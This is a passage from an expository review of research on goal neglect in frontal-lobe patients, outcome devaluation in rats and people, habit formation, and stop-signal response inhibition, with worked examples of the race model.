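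Nearly all the healthy adults who scored more than one standard deviation below average on this test neglected the sign, and none who scored more than one standard deviation above average did. But few people were at either extreme, and the overall correlation was modest (0.38). It was higher (0.54) in a second group of 41 people aged 60 to 70. Neglect had almost no relation to vocabulary there (0.05), so difficulty with the wording of the instructions is unlikely to explain the neglect.

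Duncan and colleagues concluded that *g* largely reflects how the frontal lobes control behaviour. The traditional objection is that many patients with frontal damage have normal IQs. Duncan and Baddeley tested three such patients, who had IQs between 126 and 130 on the Wechsler scale but scored about 30 points lower on the Culture Fair test. The Wechsler scale averages many varied subtests, each of which may depend only slightly on *g*, so a patient could score well despite having serious trouble with new tasks.

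The researchers chose these three for their high Wechsler scores, and people chosen for a high score on one test usually do somewhat worse on another. But this probably doesn't explain a 30-point drop. The seven patients with head injuries, who were not chosen this way, also scored 11 points below similar healthy people on the Culture Fair test.

Iveson, Della Sala and Anderson, in *Goal neglect, fluid intelligence and processing speed*, also used a letter task, but found that fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, had little to do with how often people ignored the rules. Among older adults, neglect depended on how quickly they processed information, and it became more common when the letters appeared faster. Some people may therefore notice the sign but not have time to act on it. Lack of time can't easily explain the results from Duncan and Baddeley's older group, because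 everyone in it eventually followed the rule at the original speed once the experimenter began pointing out mistakes.

### How much the instructions contain

Neglect might become more likely as people have more to do at once. In another of Duncan and Baddeley's experiments, 38 people did the letter task while also pressing a key whenever a dot appeared above or below the letters. Half heard about the dots before the instructions for the letter task, and half heard about them afterwards.

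People who heard about the dots first missed an average of 3.17 early dots in the first 12 trials, while those who heard about them last missed 6.61, although both groups were doing the same two tasks. Their neglect of the plus and minus signs didn't depend on the order of the instructions, perhaps because the rule about the signs came late in a long explanation either way. Duncan and Baddeley caution that the groups were small and that the result needs to be replicated.

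*Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2013) describes an experiment, published by Duncan and colleagues in 2008, that separated what people had to do from what they had heard about. Participants saw two digits, each inside a coloured shape. If the shapes matched in colour or in form, but not both, participants had to press a key on the side of the larger digit. Otherwise, they had to do nothing.

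One group learned only this task. The other also learned to add the digits whenever they appeared without shapes. The experimenters then told this second group that digits would not appear without shapes in the main part of the experiment, and they never did. Even so, people in this group were much more likely to neglect part of the instructions, for example by pressing a key when the shapes matched in both respects.

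The extra rule couldn't have distracted them by giving them more to do, because they never had to use it. Duncan and colleagues proposed that people turn instructions into a task model, a mental representation of the rules and facts the task requires. Its capacity is limited, so the rules compete for a place in it. A rule that loses this competition may have no effect on behaviour even though the person can still state it.

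Bhandari and Duncan found that whether people neglected a rule depended less on the total number of rules than on how the rules were grouped. They gave 32 adults tasks with two parts, such as one about vehicles and one about books. In the vehicle part, people normally touched a box containing a lower-case letter, but if a dot appeared under the box, they had to touch the dot instead. Adding rules about which vehicle to look at made people more likely to neglect this kind of exception, but adding rules to the other part made no difference.

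This seems to conflict with the 2008 result, in which a rule for a different task increased neglect. But both tasks in that experiment used pairs of digits, so people may have found it hard to keep the rules apart.

Bhandari and Duncan also found that neglect developed over the first few trials, as people began to put the instructions into practice. They suggest that acting on a complex set of rules requires breaking it into parts and focusing on the few rules relevant to the next decision. If so, a person could remember all the instructions and still fail to apply the right rule when it was needed.

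In *Characterising goal neglect by investigating the effects of complexity and task structure*, Biondo (2018) analysed when people made errors. Early errors looked more like the result of a faulty model of the task, while later ones looked more like failures to keep watching for the cue.

### F.K. and the cue he was supposed to ignore

Unlike these experiments, F.K.'s visual searches presented a strong temptation. An irrelevant cue often led him to choose the wrong item, although he could repeat his instructions. According to Iaccarino and colleagues, carbon monoxide poisoning had damaged his medial frontal and temporal lobes and his cingulate cortex.

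In *Constraints on task-based control of behaviour following frontal lobe damage*, the patient F.K. followed a cue even when it was always wrong. He could gain nothing by doing so, whereas a cue that was sometimes right might have been a useful hint. He followed the cue less often when he paid less attention to it and, more surprisingly, when the target was harder to identify. The researchers concluded that he had trouble applying his knowledge of the task quickly enough to compete with the cue. A harder target may have helped by slowing him down.

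The cue could also affect F.K. without matching an item exactly. In *Separating top-down and bottom-up cueing of attention from response inhibition*, he saw a word or a picture and then searched for a target. Items related to the cue in meaning or appearance strongly influenced his search. A link in meaning isn't visible on the screen, so he must have relied on memory. Something he had recently seen and was apparently still keeping in mind, as well as what was in view, could therefore influence his response more than the instruction did.

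F.K. couldn't name the ink colour of a word that spelled a different colour. But when such a word was the cue, its ink colour drew his attention to an item of the same colour in the display. So he had registered the colour but couldn't use it to give the right answer. Naming the colour requires selecting a weaker response that suits the task over a stronger one, reading the word. Miller and Cohen (2001) regard this kind of selection as one of the most basic features of goal-directed behaviour.

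The researchers who tested F.K., quoted by Iaccarino and colleagues, inferred that he failed to give the task's goal priority over other information in working memory (what a person is currently keeping in mind). They also inferred that he had trouble inhibiting a response once irrelevant information had activated it. Someone with only the first fault might attend to the wrong item but stop before choosing it, while someone with only the second would usually attend to the right item but struggle to hold back after a lapse. F.K. seems to have had both, so showing that the faults can occur separately would require patients who have only one.

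### What a stated goal still has to do

A person can therefore have a goal and be able to report it, even though it has little effect on what they do. To control behaviour, the goal also has to bias the competition between possible actions.

Duncan and Baddeley suggest that each candidate goal in this competition has a weight reflecting its importance, and that a person pursues the one with the greatest weight. Some candidates come from what is happening around the person, and others are steps towards goals the person already has. Always suppressing the influence of the surroundings would be a mistake. For example, somebody who goes into the kitchen to make breakfast and finds that the cat has let a bird loose should probably deal with the bird first. On this account, an instruction is another candidate goal, and healthy people in an experiment usually give it enough weight to control what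 they do, while some patients don't.

Giving the instruction too little weight resembles lowering *w*, the weight of input from above, in Cooper and Shallice's model. In the letter task, though, the plus sign in the middle of the screen doesn't prompt any action by itself and matters only because of the instruction. A goal sometimes has to hold back a strong response, as it should have for the man with the scissors, but it also has to give importance to things that would otherwise have none.

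Duncan (1995) suggests in *Attention, intelligence and the frontal lobes* that selecting goals is most important when a situation is new or the surroundings give little indication of what to do. That fits L.E.'s behaviour, since he used irrelevant objects most often between tasks, when the examiners had stopped telling him what to do.

### Whether people had only learned the instruction weakly

A simpler explanation is that people neglect instructions they haven't learned well enough. Asking what a plus sign means reminds a person of the rule, so even a weak memory may be enough to answer. Following the rule without a reminder, while new letters keep appearing, probably requires a stronger memory. If so, stating a rule and acting on it could depend on the same memory, and neglect wouldn't require a separate failure to give the goal priority.

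Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, gave 88 people two tasks with five rules each and questioned them until they could answer correctly about every rule. They counted a rule as neglected if a person responded correctly on fewer than 25% of the trials that required it. This happened with 28% of the rules. In 65% of those cases the person could still state the rule at the end, so forgetting might explain the other 35%.

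How well people followed the rules correlated at 0.57 with their scores on the Culture Fair intelligence test, and the correlation was the same after Duncan and colleagues excluded every rule that people couldn't recall. Complete forgetting therefore doesn't explain the correlation, but weak learning still could, because people may have learned some rules well enough to recall them when asked but not well enough to follow them.

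Bhandari and Duncan's results are harder to explain by weak learning. If people neglect rules because they have too much to learn, adding rules to either part of a task should make neglect more likely, but only adding them to the same part as the neglected rule did. Weak learning could still explain this if closely related rules are easier to confuse in memory.

Prompts are less decisive evidence than they might seem, because repeating a rule or correcting a mistake also teaches the rule again. Duncan and Baddeley tried a better method with half of their older participants, putting large arrows around the plus or minus sign to draw attention to it without saying what it meant. More people began following the rule after the researchers introduced the arrows or questions, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

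Weak learning also does not easily explain why F.K. improved after a longer delay, because a poorly learned instruction should have stayed the same or weakened with the extra time.

The man with the scissors is the hardest case for the weak-learning explanation. His instruction was short, someone had just reminded him of it, and he was saying it while he cut the string. Learning it better probably would not have stopped him.

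## Acting for an outcome that is no longer wanted

The man with the scissors knew his instruction and cut the string anyway. A person might also keep working for something they know they no longer want. *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection in the primate orbitofrontal cortex* connects these two failures by suggesting that in goal neglect, the processes that select goals may have poor access to what the person knows about likely outcomes and their value. Researchers can test for the second failure without giving instructions, so they can study it in animals as well as in people.

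### Two criteria for a goal-directed action

A hungry rat may press a lever only because pressing in that box has produced food before. In that case the sight of the lever triggers the press, and the rat need not represent the food at all, even if it looks as though it is trying to get food. Moving towards food isn't much better evidence that an animal is pursuing a goal. It may run to its bowl because the bowl has come to signal food, without knowing that running gets it fed.

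The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine proposed two criteria for calling an action goal-directed, which de Wit, Kindt and colleagues explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018). The agent must know that the action produces the outcome, and it must decide whether to act by evaluating the outcome in light of its current needs. A rat that no longer wanted pellets but didn't know which lever produced them would have no reason to avoid either lever.

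Each criterion has its own test. In outcome devaluation, experimenters make the outcome unwanted and see whether the animal works less for it. In contingency degradation, they change the relation between the action and the outcome, for example by delivering food just as often when the animal does nothing.

### Training, devaluation and a test without food

Hart, Bradfield and Balleine (2018), in *Prefrontal Corticostriatal Disconnection Blocks the Acquisition of Goal-Directed Action*, used a fairly typical version of the devaluation experiment:

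1. For 11 days, hungry rats pressed one lever for grain pellets and another for sugar solution. By the end, about one press in 20 paid off.
2. The rats then had an hour in a different box with as much as they wanted of one of the two foods.
3. Immediately afterwards, they had ten minutes with both levers, neither of which delivered anything. The researchers repeated the test the next day with the other food.

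The second food is a control. A rat that was merely less hungry would press both levers less, so if it avoids only the lever for the food it has just eaten, it must be using something more specific than its general level of hunger. Other experimenters devalue a food by injecting the rat with lithium chloride after it eats, which causes nausea and leads the rat to dislike that food.

Experimenters withhold food during the test because a rat could otherwise pass by learning during it. Suppose a rat stores only one number for each lever, based on the results of past presses. After each press, that lever's number moves a tenth of the way towards the value of what the rat has just received. Both numbers start at 10, but the rat has eaten so many pellets that another one is worth only 1. If food is available in the test, every press delivers it.

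| | Pellet lever | Sugar lever |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the test | 10 | 10 |
| After ten presses of each lever, with food | 4.1 | 10 |
| After ten presses of each lever, without food | 3.5 | 3.5 |

If lever presses produce food, this rat soon prefers the sugar lever, although it has never represented what either lever produces. If they produce no food, the two numbers fall together and no preference appears. A rat that does represent the outcomes can prefer the sugar lever from its first press.

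*The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000) reports on rats with damage to part of the cortex involved in taste. They learned to press levers and pull chains normally, but devaluing a food affected their behaviour less than usual. This problem appeared only when no food was given during the test.

### Damage to the rat's prelimbic cortex

In 1998, Balleine and Dickinson reported that rats did not respond to either devaluation or contingency degradation if their prelimbic cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, had been damaged before training. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* points out that damage to the insular cortex impaired only the response to devaluation. Rats with insular damage apparently knew that pressing produced food but made poor use of the food's current value. Those with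 prelimbic damage seemed either not to have learned what pressing produced or to be unable to use that knowledge.

Corbit and Balleine (2003), in *The role of prelimbic cortex in instrumental conditioning*, also found that rats with prelimbic damage could not choose between levers based on what each had produced. These rats were slower than the others to learn to press, so they might have learned less about the levers. But prelimbic damage has the same effect in devaluation experiments where the damaged rats learn as quickly as healthy ones.

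In one respect, prelimbic damage makes a rat behave as though it had been trained for a long time. A healthy rat that has earned about 50 rewards by pressing a lever presses less after eating its fill of that reward. After about 500 rewards, it presses roughly as much for a food it has just filled up on as for one it hasn't, which is how experimenters usually identify a habit. In rats with prelimbic damage, filling up on the reward makes no clear difference at either stage. Damage to the infralimbic cortex, just below, has the opposite effect, which makes this a double dissociation. Even after 500 rewards, rats with infralimbic damage still press less for a food they have just filled up on.

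Rats with prelimbic damage still lose their appetite for a food after eating their fill of it. They reject it and visit the food tray less often. But the damage stops this loss of appetite from affecting which lever they press.

The prelimbic cortex seems to matter mainly for learning what an action produces, and less for using that knowledge later. Damage after training generally leaves the devaluation effect intact. Hart and colleagues traced part of the learning to a connection between the prelimbic cortex and the dorsomedial striatum, a part of the basal ganglia that researchers usually compare with the human caudate nucleus. They cut every route between the two regions in seven rats. Another 23 rats had some of the same damage but kept at least one route.

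Unlike the seven, the 23 pressed less for the food they had just eaten. The seven also seemed to press less overall, which could have hidden a preference. The four most active of them pressed 5.4 times a minute for the wanted food and 4.2 times for the unwanted one. That difference wasn't significant, but four rats are too few to rule out a real preference. Five other rats provide better evidence. The researchers had excluded them because the surgery had missed or only partly destroyed one of its targets, and all five pressed more for the wanted food.

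In a final experiment, Hart and colleagues used a drug to interrupt the connection just before each of two training sessions. The rats later failed to adjust to devaluation, even though they received no drug before the test. They must therefore need the connection while they are learning.

This makes the result harder to apply to people who use objects inappropriately. Most of them learned what cups and scissors do decades before their brain damage. If the human frontal lobes worked just like the rat's prelimbic cortex, damage should make it hard to learn the results of new actions, but patients should still be able to use what they already knew. Their trouble with familiar objects would then need another explanation.

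### People with ventromedial prefrontal damage

The closest human evidence comes from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower part of the frontal lobe's inner surface and the adjoining area above the eyes. L.E. and P.G., who both used objects incidentally, had damage in or near this region. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reviews early cases in which such damage profoundly changed people's personality and behaviour.

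Reber, Feinstein and colleagues (2017), in *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making following lesions to the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, used a devaluation test to compare six of these patients with healthy people and with patients who had temporal lobe damage. Manohar and Akam (2017) describe the procedure in *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires*. Participants pressed two keys to get capsules of food from two vending machines. One machine gave a sweet food and the other a savoury food, and participants liked the two equally at first. They then ate as much as they could of one food and went back to the keys, knowing that they would later eat everything they earned.

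Both comparison groups now chose that food less often, but the six patients chose it as often as before. Yet the patients had learned to use the keys normally and, like the others, rated the food as less desirable after eating so much of it. Their behaviour looks a lot like goal neglect, except that nobody had given them a rule to keep in mind.

In this test, unlike the usual one, the machines still delivered capsules. Manohar and Akam point out that the healthy participants may have changed their choices by learning during the test. If so, the patients' problem could be a general difficulty in changing what they had learned. Other studies have found that people with this damage have trouble when a choice stops being rewarded.

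This explanation is somewhat less likely because participants didn't eat the capsules until later, so they couldn't learn from the unpleasant taste during the test. Seeing an unwanted capsule might have been enough for them to learn, though. Manohar and Akam suggest telling participants that the food will arrive after the test, and adding a comparison in which one key stops working. Patients who adjusted to the broken key but not to the unwanted food would have a problem specific to the value of outcomes.

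Healthy people can pass the stricter version of the test, in which the food is not delivered. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes an experiment by Valentin and colleagues in which people worked less for a food after filling up on it. Activity in the lower part of the orbitofrontal cortex also fell when they chose the action that had led to that food.

*Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* tested 23 people with damage in various parts of the brain. Most people persist with a chosen goal for longer than they should, but those with ventromedial damage did so less. Reber's patients, in contrast, seemed to persist too much. Both results would make sense if the ventromedial region helps a goal influence behaviour. A person whose goals had little influence might abandon a chosen goal early, and might also keep pressing a key regardless of what they wanted to eat.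 This explanation is tentative, because the tasks were very different and the link with ventromedial damage only just passed the statistical threshold in the goal-commitment study.

Rat and human prefrontal areas do not correspond neatly, so it would be wrong to treat the ventromedial prefrontal cortex as the human version of the prelimbic cortex. *Large-scale coupling of prefrontal activity patterns as a mechanism for cognitive control* notes that rodents lack anatomical features of the primate prefrontal cortex, and that researchers have disagreed about how to define the rodent medial prefrontal cortex. Manohar and Akam also describe the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex as loosely defined.

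Areas with the same name can also do different things in different species. According to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals in goal-directed behavior*, orbitofrontal damage in rats disrupts the response to contingency degradation but not to devaluation, whereas in primates this area is important for devaluation. In *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain and goal-directed behavior*, Stein, Ruge and colleagues (2025) studied 59 healthy people and found that activity in a different region, on the outer surface of the left frontal lobe, carried information about the coming outcome. People with a stronger signal there adjusted more to devaluation. Stein and colleagues describe this finding as preliminary.

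The comparison between species therefore can't show which human brain region does what. But in both rats and people, brain damage can leave an individual able to learn an action and to lose interest in its outcome, without that loss of interest affecting the action.

### Attempts to train habits in healthy people

Utilization behaviour might consist of habits that goals no longer inhibit. If human habits work as they do in rats, long practice should also make healthy people insensitive to devaluation. Tricomi and colleagues reported this in 2009, in an experiment with 31 participants. After filling up on a snack, people who had pressed keys for snacks over three days kept responding for it more than people who had trained for only one day.

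De Wit and colleagues ran five experiments, two of which repeated Tricomi's, and in none of them did longer training make people more likely to keep acting for an outcome they no longer wanted. In one of the other three, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid a shock to the left or right wrist. One group had 6 training trials and the other had 99. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told participants that they would receive no more shocks there. A person acting purely from habit would keep pressing the pedal for that wrist, but the group with more training did not do this more than the other group.

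Small samples are unlikely to explain all five failures, since each group had at least 24 people. But 99 trials in one sitting is very little practice compared with a lifetime of drinking from cups. The experiments show that habits are hard to create in the laboratory, but provide much less evidence about habits people already have.

Later studies have had similar trouble. *The evaluation of devaluation* describes a version of Tricomi's experiment with money instead of food, and again longer training made no difference. The paper suggests that some apparent habits result from poor devaluation. People may not eat enough to lose interest in a snack, or may be confused about what the task is for. Other researchers had suggested that people form habits so quickly that even brief training produces the full effect. Changing the test hasn't solved the problem either. Molinero, Martínez-López and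 colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used a form of contingency degradation in which responding prevented the reward.

Limiting the time people have to respond seems to reveal habits better. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, participants switched between two sets of learned responses. Participants with more practice were more biased towards the practised set when they responded in about half a second to a second. The bias had largely gone when they took two and a half to three seconds. Healthy people may therefore form habits readily but override them when they have time. F.K. likewise made fewer mistakes when a harder search slowed him down.

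Someone may fail a devaluation test because they have a strong habit or because the outcome only weakly controls their actions, and the test alone can't distinguish the two. De Wit and colleagues favour weak control as the explanation for people with compulsive disorders. It seems the better explanation for Reber's patients too, since they had little practice with the keys.

### Testing utilization behaviour and anarchic hand

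C.U. ate the examiner's apple just after a meal. This was close to a devaluation test, but nobody had established that he no longer wanted an apple, and eating it suggests that he might still have wanted one. Experimenters check that devaluation has worked by offering the food directly to see whether the subject refuses it, and C.U. would have failed that check.

A proper test could use two familiar foods in their usual packets. The patient would eat as much as he wanted of one, rate how much he still wanted each, and then do a listening task, a situation in which L.E. often used objects, with an empty packet of each food in view. If objects alone trigger the behaviour, the patient should reach for both packets equally. If he has goals but isn't aware of them, he should reach less for the packet of the food he has had enough of, even if he can't explain why. A patient like Reber's would say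 he wanted no more of that food but open its packet anyway.

The examiner would have to leave the room, because otherwise the social hypothesis could also explain why a patient opened both packets.

Anarchic hand offers a better comparison, because both hands belong to a person with one appetite. To test whether that appetite influences the anarchic hand, an examiner could ask a patient to keep both hands still and count how often the anarchic hand grabbed at each packet. Asking her to press keys would not work as well, because she would intend those movements.

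*Premotor cortex is critical for goal-directed actions* reports on mice with damage to the secondary motor area, which researchers often compare with the premotor and supplementary motor areas in people. Healthy and damaged mice pressed a lever for food in two settings, one that encouraged goal-directed pressing and one that encouraged habits. Healthy mice pressed less when the food was devalued, but only in the first setting. The damaged mice did not press less in either setting, though they ate normal amounts.

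This fits the idea that losing the supplementary motor area stops what an animal wants from influencing its actions, but the evidence is limited. The researchers analysed the two groups separately, and the difference between settings in healthy mice only just reached significance. A mouse pressing a lever is also quite different from a hand grabbing an ice cream.

Even if an anarchic hand left unwanted food alone, this wouldn't prove that its actions served a goal, because the food may simply attract less attention. Rats with prelimbic damage, similarly, still visit the food tray less when they are full. A knob that gave chocolate when turned left and crisps when turned right would avoid this problem. The knob looks the same whichever food the patient wants, so a preference for one direction would have to depend on her having learned which food each turn produces.

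## Stopping an action that has been prepared

A person may stop wanting something when she is already reaching for it. She then has to cancel the movement, which might take more than preferring a different outcome. According to one influential theory, the brain has a mechanism specifically for cancelling actions. Other researchers think that a sufficiently active goal suppresses competing actions by itself.

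### Four kinds of inhibition

Researchers use the word "inhibition" for at least four abilities.

| What the person does | Example | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't start an action | Leaving someone else's glass alone | Go/no-go task: respond to most signals, but not to one kind |
| Cancels an action after starting it | Halting halfway to the glass when its owner objects | Stop-signal task |
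| Resists a distracting response | Naming the colour of a word instead of reading it | Stroop test |
| Decides for herself to hold back | Thinking better of a second biscuit | Tasks in which people choose whether to press a key |

According to *Assessing Impulsivity in Humans and Rodents*, the stop-signal task is the only standard test of cancelling an action. Tests of whether people can refrain from starting an action may reveal little about whether they can cancel one.

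Brain damage can affect one form of inhibition and spare another. In *Dorsal Posterior Parietal Cortex Lesions Disrupt Spatial‐ but Not Motor‐Based Inhibition* (Ouerfelli‐Ethier, Jurkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), people with damage to the upper part of the parietal cortex showed abnormal inhibition in a spatial attention task but could stop a movement normally. This is only a single dissociation, so the attention task may just have been harder.

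The patients with frontal damage also failed in different ways, so a single faulty stopping mechanism may not explain both cases. C.U. started on an apple he should have left alone, and F.K. responded to cues he was meant to ignore.

### The race between going and stopping

In the stop-signal task, people press a left or right key as fast as they can to show which way an arrow points. On about a quarter of trials, a stop signal such as a tone follows the arrow after a short delay, and they have to try not to press. Researchers can't time a successful stop directly because it produces no response.

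Logan and Cowan (1984), in *On the Ability to Inhibit Thought and Action*, solved this by treating each trial as a race. The arrow starts a go process, and the signal starts a separate stop process. The response escapes if the go process finishes first:

go finishing time < stop-signal delay + stop-signal reaction time

The stop-signal reaction time is the estimated time a person needs to cancel an action already under way. Researchers estimate it using how long people usually take to respond on trials without a stop signal, and the proportion of stop-signal trials on which they respond anyway. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) recommends the method shown in the following invented example, though a real experiment needs far more trials.

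Suppose a woman's reaction times on ten trials without a signal are 380, 410, 430, 450, 470, 490, 520, 550, 600 and 700 ms. When the signal comes 250 ms after the arrow, she fails to stop on 40% of trials. If the two processes don't affect each other, the responses she fails to stop should be her fastest 40%. The stop process must therefore finish at about the time of her fourth-fastest response, 450 ms after the arrow. It started at 250 ms, so her stop-signal reaction time is 450 − 250 = 200 ms.

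The model then predicts how often she will fail at other delays.

| Stop-signal delay | Stop process finishes | Responses that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 400 ms | 1 in 10 |
| 250 ms | 450 ms | 4 in 10, counting the one at the boundary |
| 300 ms | 500 ms | 6 in 10 |

The race model also predicts that escaped responses will be faster than usual, averaging about 418 ms at the 250 ms delay, compared with 500 ms on trials without a signal. Verbruggen and colleagues advise researchers not to estimate the stop-signal reaction time if a person's escaped responses are slower than their ordinary ones, because the model probably doesn't apply.

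Most experiments adjust the delay before the stop signal, typically making it 50 ms longer after each successful stop and 50 ms shorter after each failure, so that people stop about half the time. People can distort the measurement by waiting to see whether a stop signal will come, so researchers keep stop signals rare and tell people not to wait.

A different kind of experiment gives a similar figure for how late a person can cancel a movement. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes a game by Schultze-Kraft and colleagues in which people pressed a button with their foot whenever they liked, while a computer tried to predict the press from their brain activity and turn on a red stop light before they moved. They could still cancel if the light came on more than 200 ms before the movement began.

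The race model assumes that every stop signal starts the stop process. When one doesn't, researchers call it a trigger failure. Suppose this happens to the woman on one stop trial in six. She responds on all of those trials and on 40% of the others, which makes half of the total (1/6 + 5/6 × 0.4 = 0.5). The calculation now uses her fifth-fastest response, 470 ms, and gives a stop-signal reaction time of 220 ms, although her stop process is as fast as before. Occasional trigger failures can therefore make a person's stop process seem slower than it is.

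### Which part of the frontal lobe matters

The best-known evidence for a dedicated stopping mechanism comes from *Stop-signal inhibition disrupted by damage to right inferior frontal gyrus in humans* (Aron, Fletcher and colleagues, 2003), which compared 18 patients with right frontal lobe damage to 16 healthy people. Stop-signal reaction times averaged 239 ms in the patients and 189 ms in the healthy group, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations.

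The more damage a patient had to the right inferior frontal gyrus, a fold low on the outer surface of the frontal lobe, the slower they were to stop (r = 0.83). Damage to the medial frontal cortex also correlated with slow stopping (r = 0.51), but this correlation disappeared after the researchers accounted for damage to the inferior frontal gyrus. Aron and colleagues concluded that response inhibition has a specific location in the prefrontal cortex.

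Their patients were also slower to press the key when there was no stop signal (582 ms against 472 ms). Floden and Stuss (2006) suspected that these patients had slowed down on purpose to improve their chances of stopping. In their own study, *Inhibitory Control is Slowed in Patients with Right Superior Medial Frontal Damage*, they measured each person's speed before mentioning stop signals, then gave feedback to discourage people from slowing down.

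One study analysed results from 22 patients with frontal damage and 19 healthy people. Nine of the patients had damage high on the inner surface of the right frontal lobe, a region that includes the supplementary motor area and the neighbouring pre-supplementary motor area. These nine took an average of 309 ms to stop, compared with 247 ms for the healthy group, which made them about 0.9 standard deviations slower. Only one of the five patients with damage to the right inferior frontal gyrus was unusually slow.

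Floden and Stuss suggest that both regions contribute. The medial region might cancel a response quickly when people are responding as fast as they can, while the lateral region might help when they respond more cautiously. This is plausible, but neither study had a good sample for ruling out the other's region. Floden and Stuss had only five patients with the damage that Aron's team considered critical, and Aron's patients varied little in how much medial damage they had.

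A larger study makes it hard to single out either region. Yeung, Tsuchida and Fellows (2021), in *Causal prefrontal contributions to stop-signal task performance in humans*, tested 42 people with frontal damage and 60 healthy people. Patients were slower to stop whether the damage was on the left or right outer surface, the upper inner surface or the lower inner surface, so slow stopping doesn't reliably show where in the frontal lobe the damage is.

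However, three of these four groups were also slower to press the key, while the group with ventromedial damage was slower only to stop. Reber's patients, who kept working for food they no longer wanted, had damage in the same part of the brain. A future study could test whether the same people have both problems.

The left side may also matter for refraining from an action. Swick, Ashley and Turken (2008) concluded this in *Left inferior frontal gyrus is critical for response inhibition*. They gave a go/no-go task to 12 patients with damage to the left inferior frontal gyrus and insula, a region of cortex folded beneath the frontal and temporal lobes. But this task measures whether people start a response, so the finding doesn't directly contradict Aron's result about cancelling one.

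### Slow to stop, or failing to begin stopping

Floden and Stuss also suggested that some patients may seem slow to stop only because they sometimes fail to start stopping. Choo, Matzke and colleagues (2022), in *Right inferior frontal gyrus damage is associated with impaired initiation*, tested this with 16 patients with damage to the right inferior frontal gyrus, 16 with damage elsewhere and 32 healthy people. Their statistical model estimated these failures to start, called trigger failures, separately from the speed of stopping.

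Patients with right inferior frontal damage had trigger failures, in which the signal never starts the stop process, on about 16% of stop trials, compared with 3% for healthy people of similar age and 2% for patients with other damage. By the standard calculation, these patients took 76 ms longer to stop than the healthy people. The difference fell to about 35 ms in the model that accounts for trigger failures, which suggests that these failures caused roughly half of the apparent slowness. Choo and colleagues attribute the rest to slow registering of the signal, though the remaining difference was uncertain.

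Choo and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. In healthy people, a stop signal makes brief bursts of rhythmic activity more frequent over the frontal cortex, and similar bursts then follow over the areas that control movement. The patients' frontal bursts didn't become more frequent, but when one occurred, the bursts over the movement areas followed as usual. They concluded that the right inferior frontal gyrus helps start the process of stopping, while other regions, probably in the basal ganglia, carry it out.

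The evidence about how the patients start the stopping process is stronger than the evidence about how they carry it out. Choo and colleagues looked for the later bursts only on trials where the patients had managed to stop, so they could expect some sign of successful stopping. With 16 people in each group, the lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that the groups were the same. Reviewers for eLife, the journal that published the study, noted that the patients' lesions overlapped as much in the insula as in the right lower frontal lobe. Choo and colleagues reply that the insula becomes active too late during successful stops to be responsible for them.

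Brain imaging gives another reason to doubt that the right inferior frontal gyrus itself stops actions. In *The role of the right inferior frontal gyrus*, Hampshire, Chamberlain and colleagues (2010) showed people the same displays but changed what they had to do when the stop signal appeared. The region responded to important signals whether people then stopped a movement or made one. In *Activation of the pre-supplementary motor area but not inferior prefrontal cortex*, Chao, Luo and colleagues (2009) found that faster stopping was associated with activity in the pre-supplementary motor area instead.

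Noticing the signal may still not be enough to trigger the stop process. *Reliability of triggering the stop process is related to prefrontal-subthalamic hyperdirect pathway* (2025) links reliable triggering to a fast route from the prefrontal cortex to the subthalamic nucleus, a part of the basal ganglia that helps to halt movement. A patient could therefore notice a signal and still fail to act on it.

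### Cancelling one's own intention

In all these experiments, an external signal indicates when to stop. Nobody told C.U. to leave the apple alone, so he would have had to decide that for himself.

Brass and Haggard (2007), in *To do or not to do*, scanned the brains of people who prepared to press a key at a time of their own choosing and, on some trials, cancelled the press at the last moment. One area of the fronto-median cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain, was more active when people cancelled the press than when they completed it. Brass and Haggard proposed that this area controls the final decision about whether to act.

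Cancelling an intention is hard to study because it produces no behaviour that an experimenter can observe. *Neural correlates of intentional and stimulus-driven inhibition* points out that there is also no signal from which to time the decision. A participant might have decided at the start of a trial not to press, and so had no prepared action to cancel. The scans provide some evidence of preparation, because the supplementary motor area was more active on both kinds of trial than when people had no voluntary movement to prepare. But they don't show how far the preparation had gone.

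The participants were also told to cancel some presses and had no reason of their own to cancel one rather than another, unlike someone who refuses a biscuit because of a diet. In Scientific American's *Saying no to yourself*, a commentator imagined how a philosopher sceptical of simple laboratory tasks would react to the idea that pushing a button in a scanner could reveal something about self-control.

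Other experiments have found activity in different brain areas. *The What, the When, and the Whether of Intentional Action* reviews later studies by Kühn, Schel, Lynn and their colleagues, including one in which people could avoid pain by acting. These studies found activity in the parietal cortex, the lateral prefrontal cortic areas or the pre-supplementary motor area. The pre-supplementary motor area is also active in studies of stopping in response to a signal, so people may cancel their own intentions partly through the same mechanism. It is still unclear what makes them cancel an intention without a signal.

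### Whether stopping needs its own mechanism

*Hierarchical Organization of Bilateral Prefrontal‐Basal Ganglia Circuits for Response Inhibition Control* (2025) sets out the most influential model with a dedicated mechanism for stopping. In this model, the right inferior frontal gyrus and the pre-supplementary motor area activate parts of the basal ganglia, which then reduce the output of the motor cortex. The model largely leaves out the left hemisphere, which is a weakness given the results from patients with left-sided damage.

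Munakata and colleagues (2011) and Hampshire and Sharp (2015) instead attribute much of what looks like inhibition to goals. On their view, an active goal strengthens the actions that serve it, and those actions suppress competing actions. Cooper and Shallice's model of making coffee works similarly, without a separate mechanism for stopping actions.

This explains quite well how people avoid starting an action or resist a distraction, but less clearly how they cancel a key press when there is nothing else to do. Keeping still might count as the rival action, but it would have to overtake an almost complete response within about a fifth of a second.

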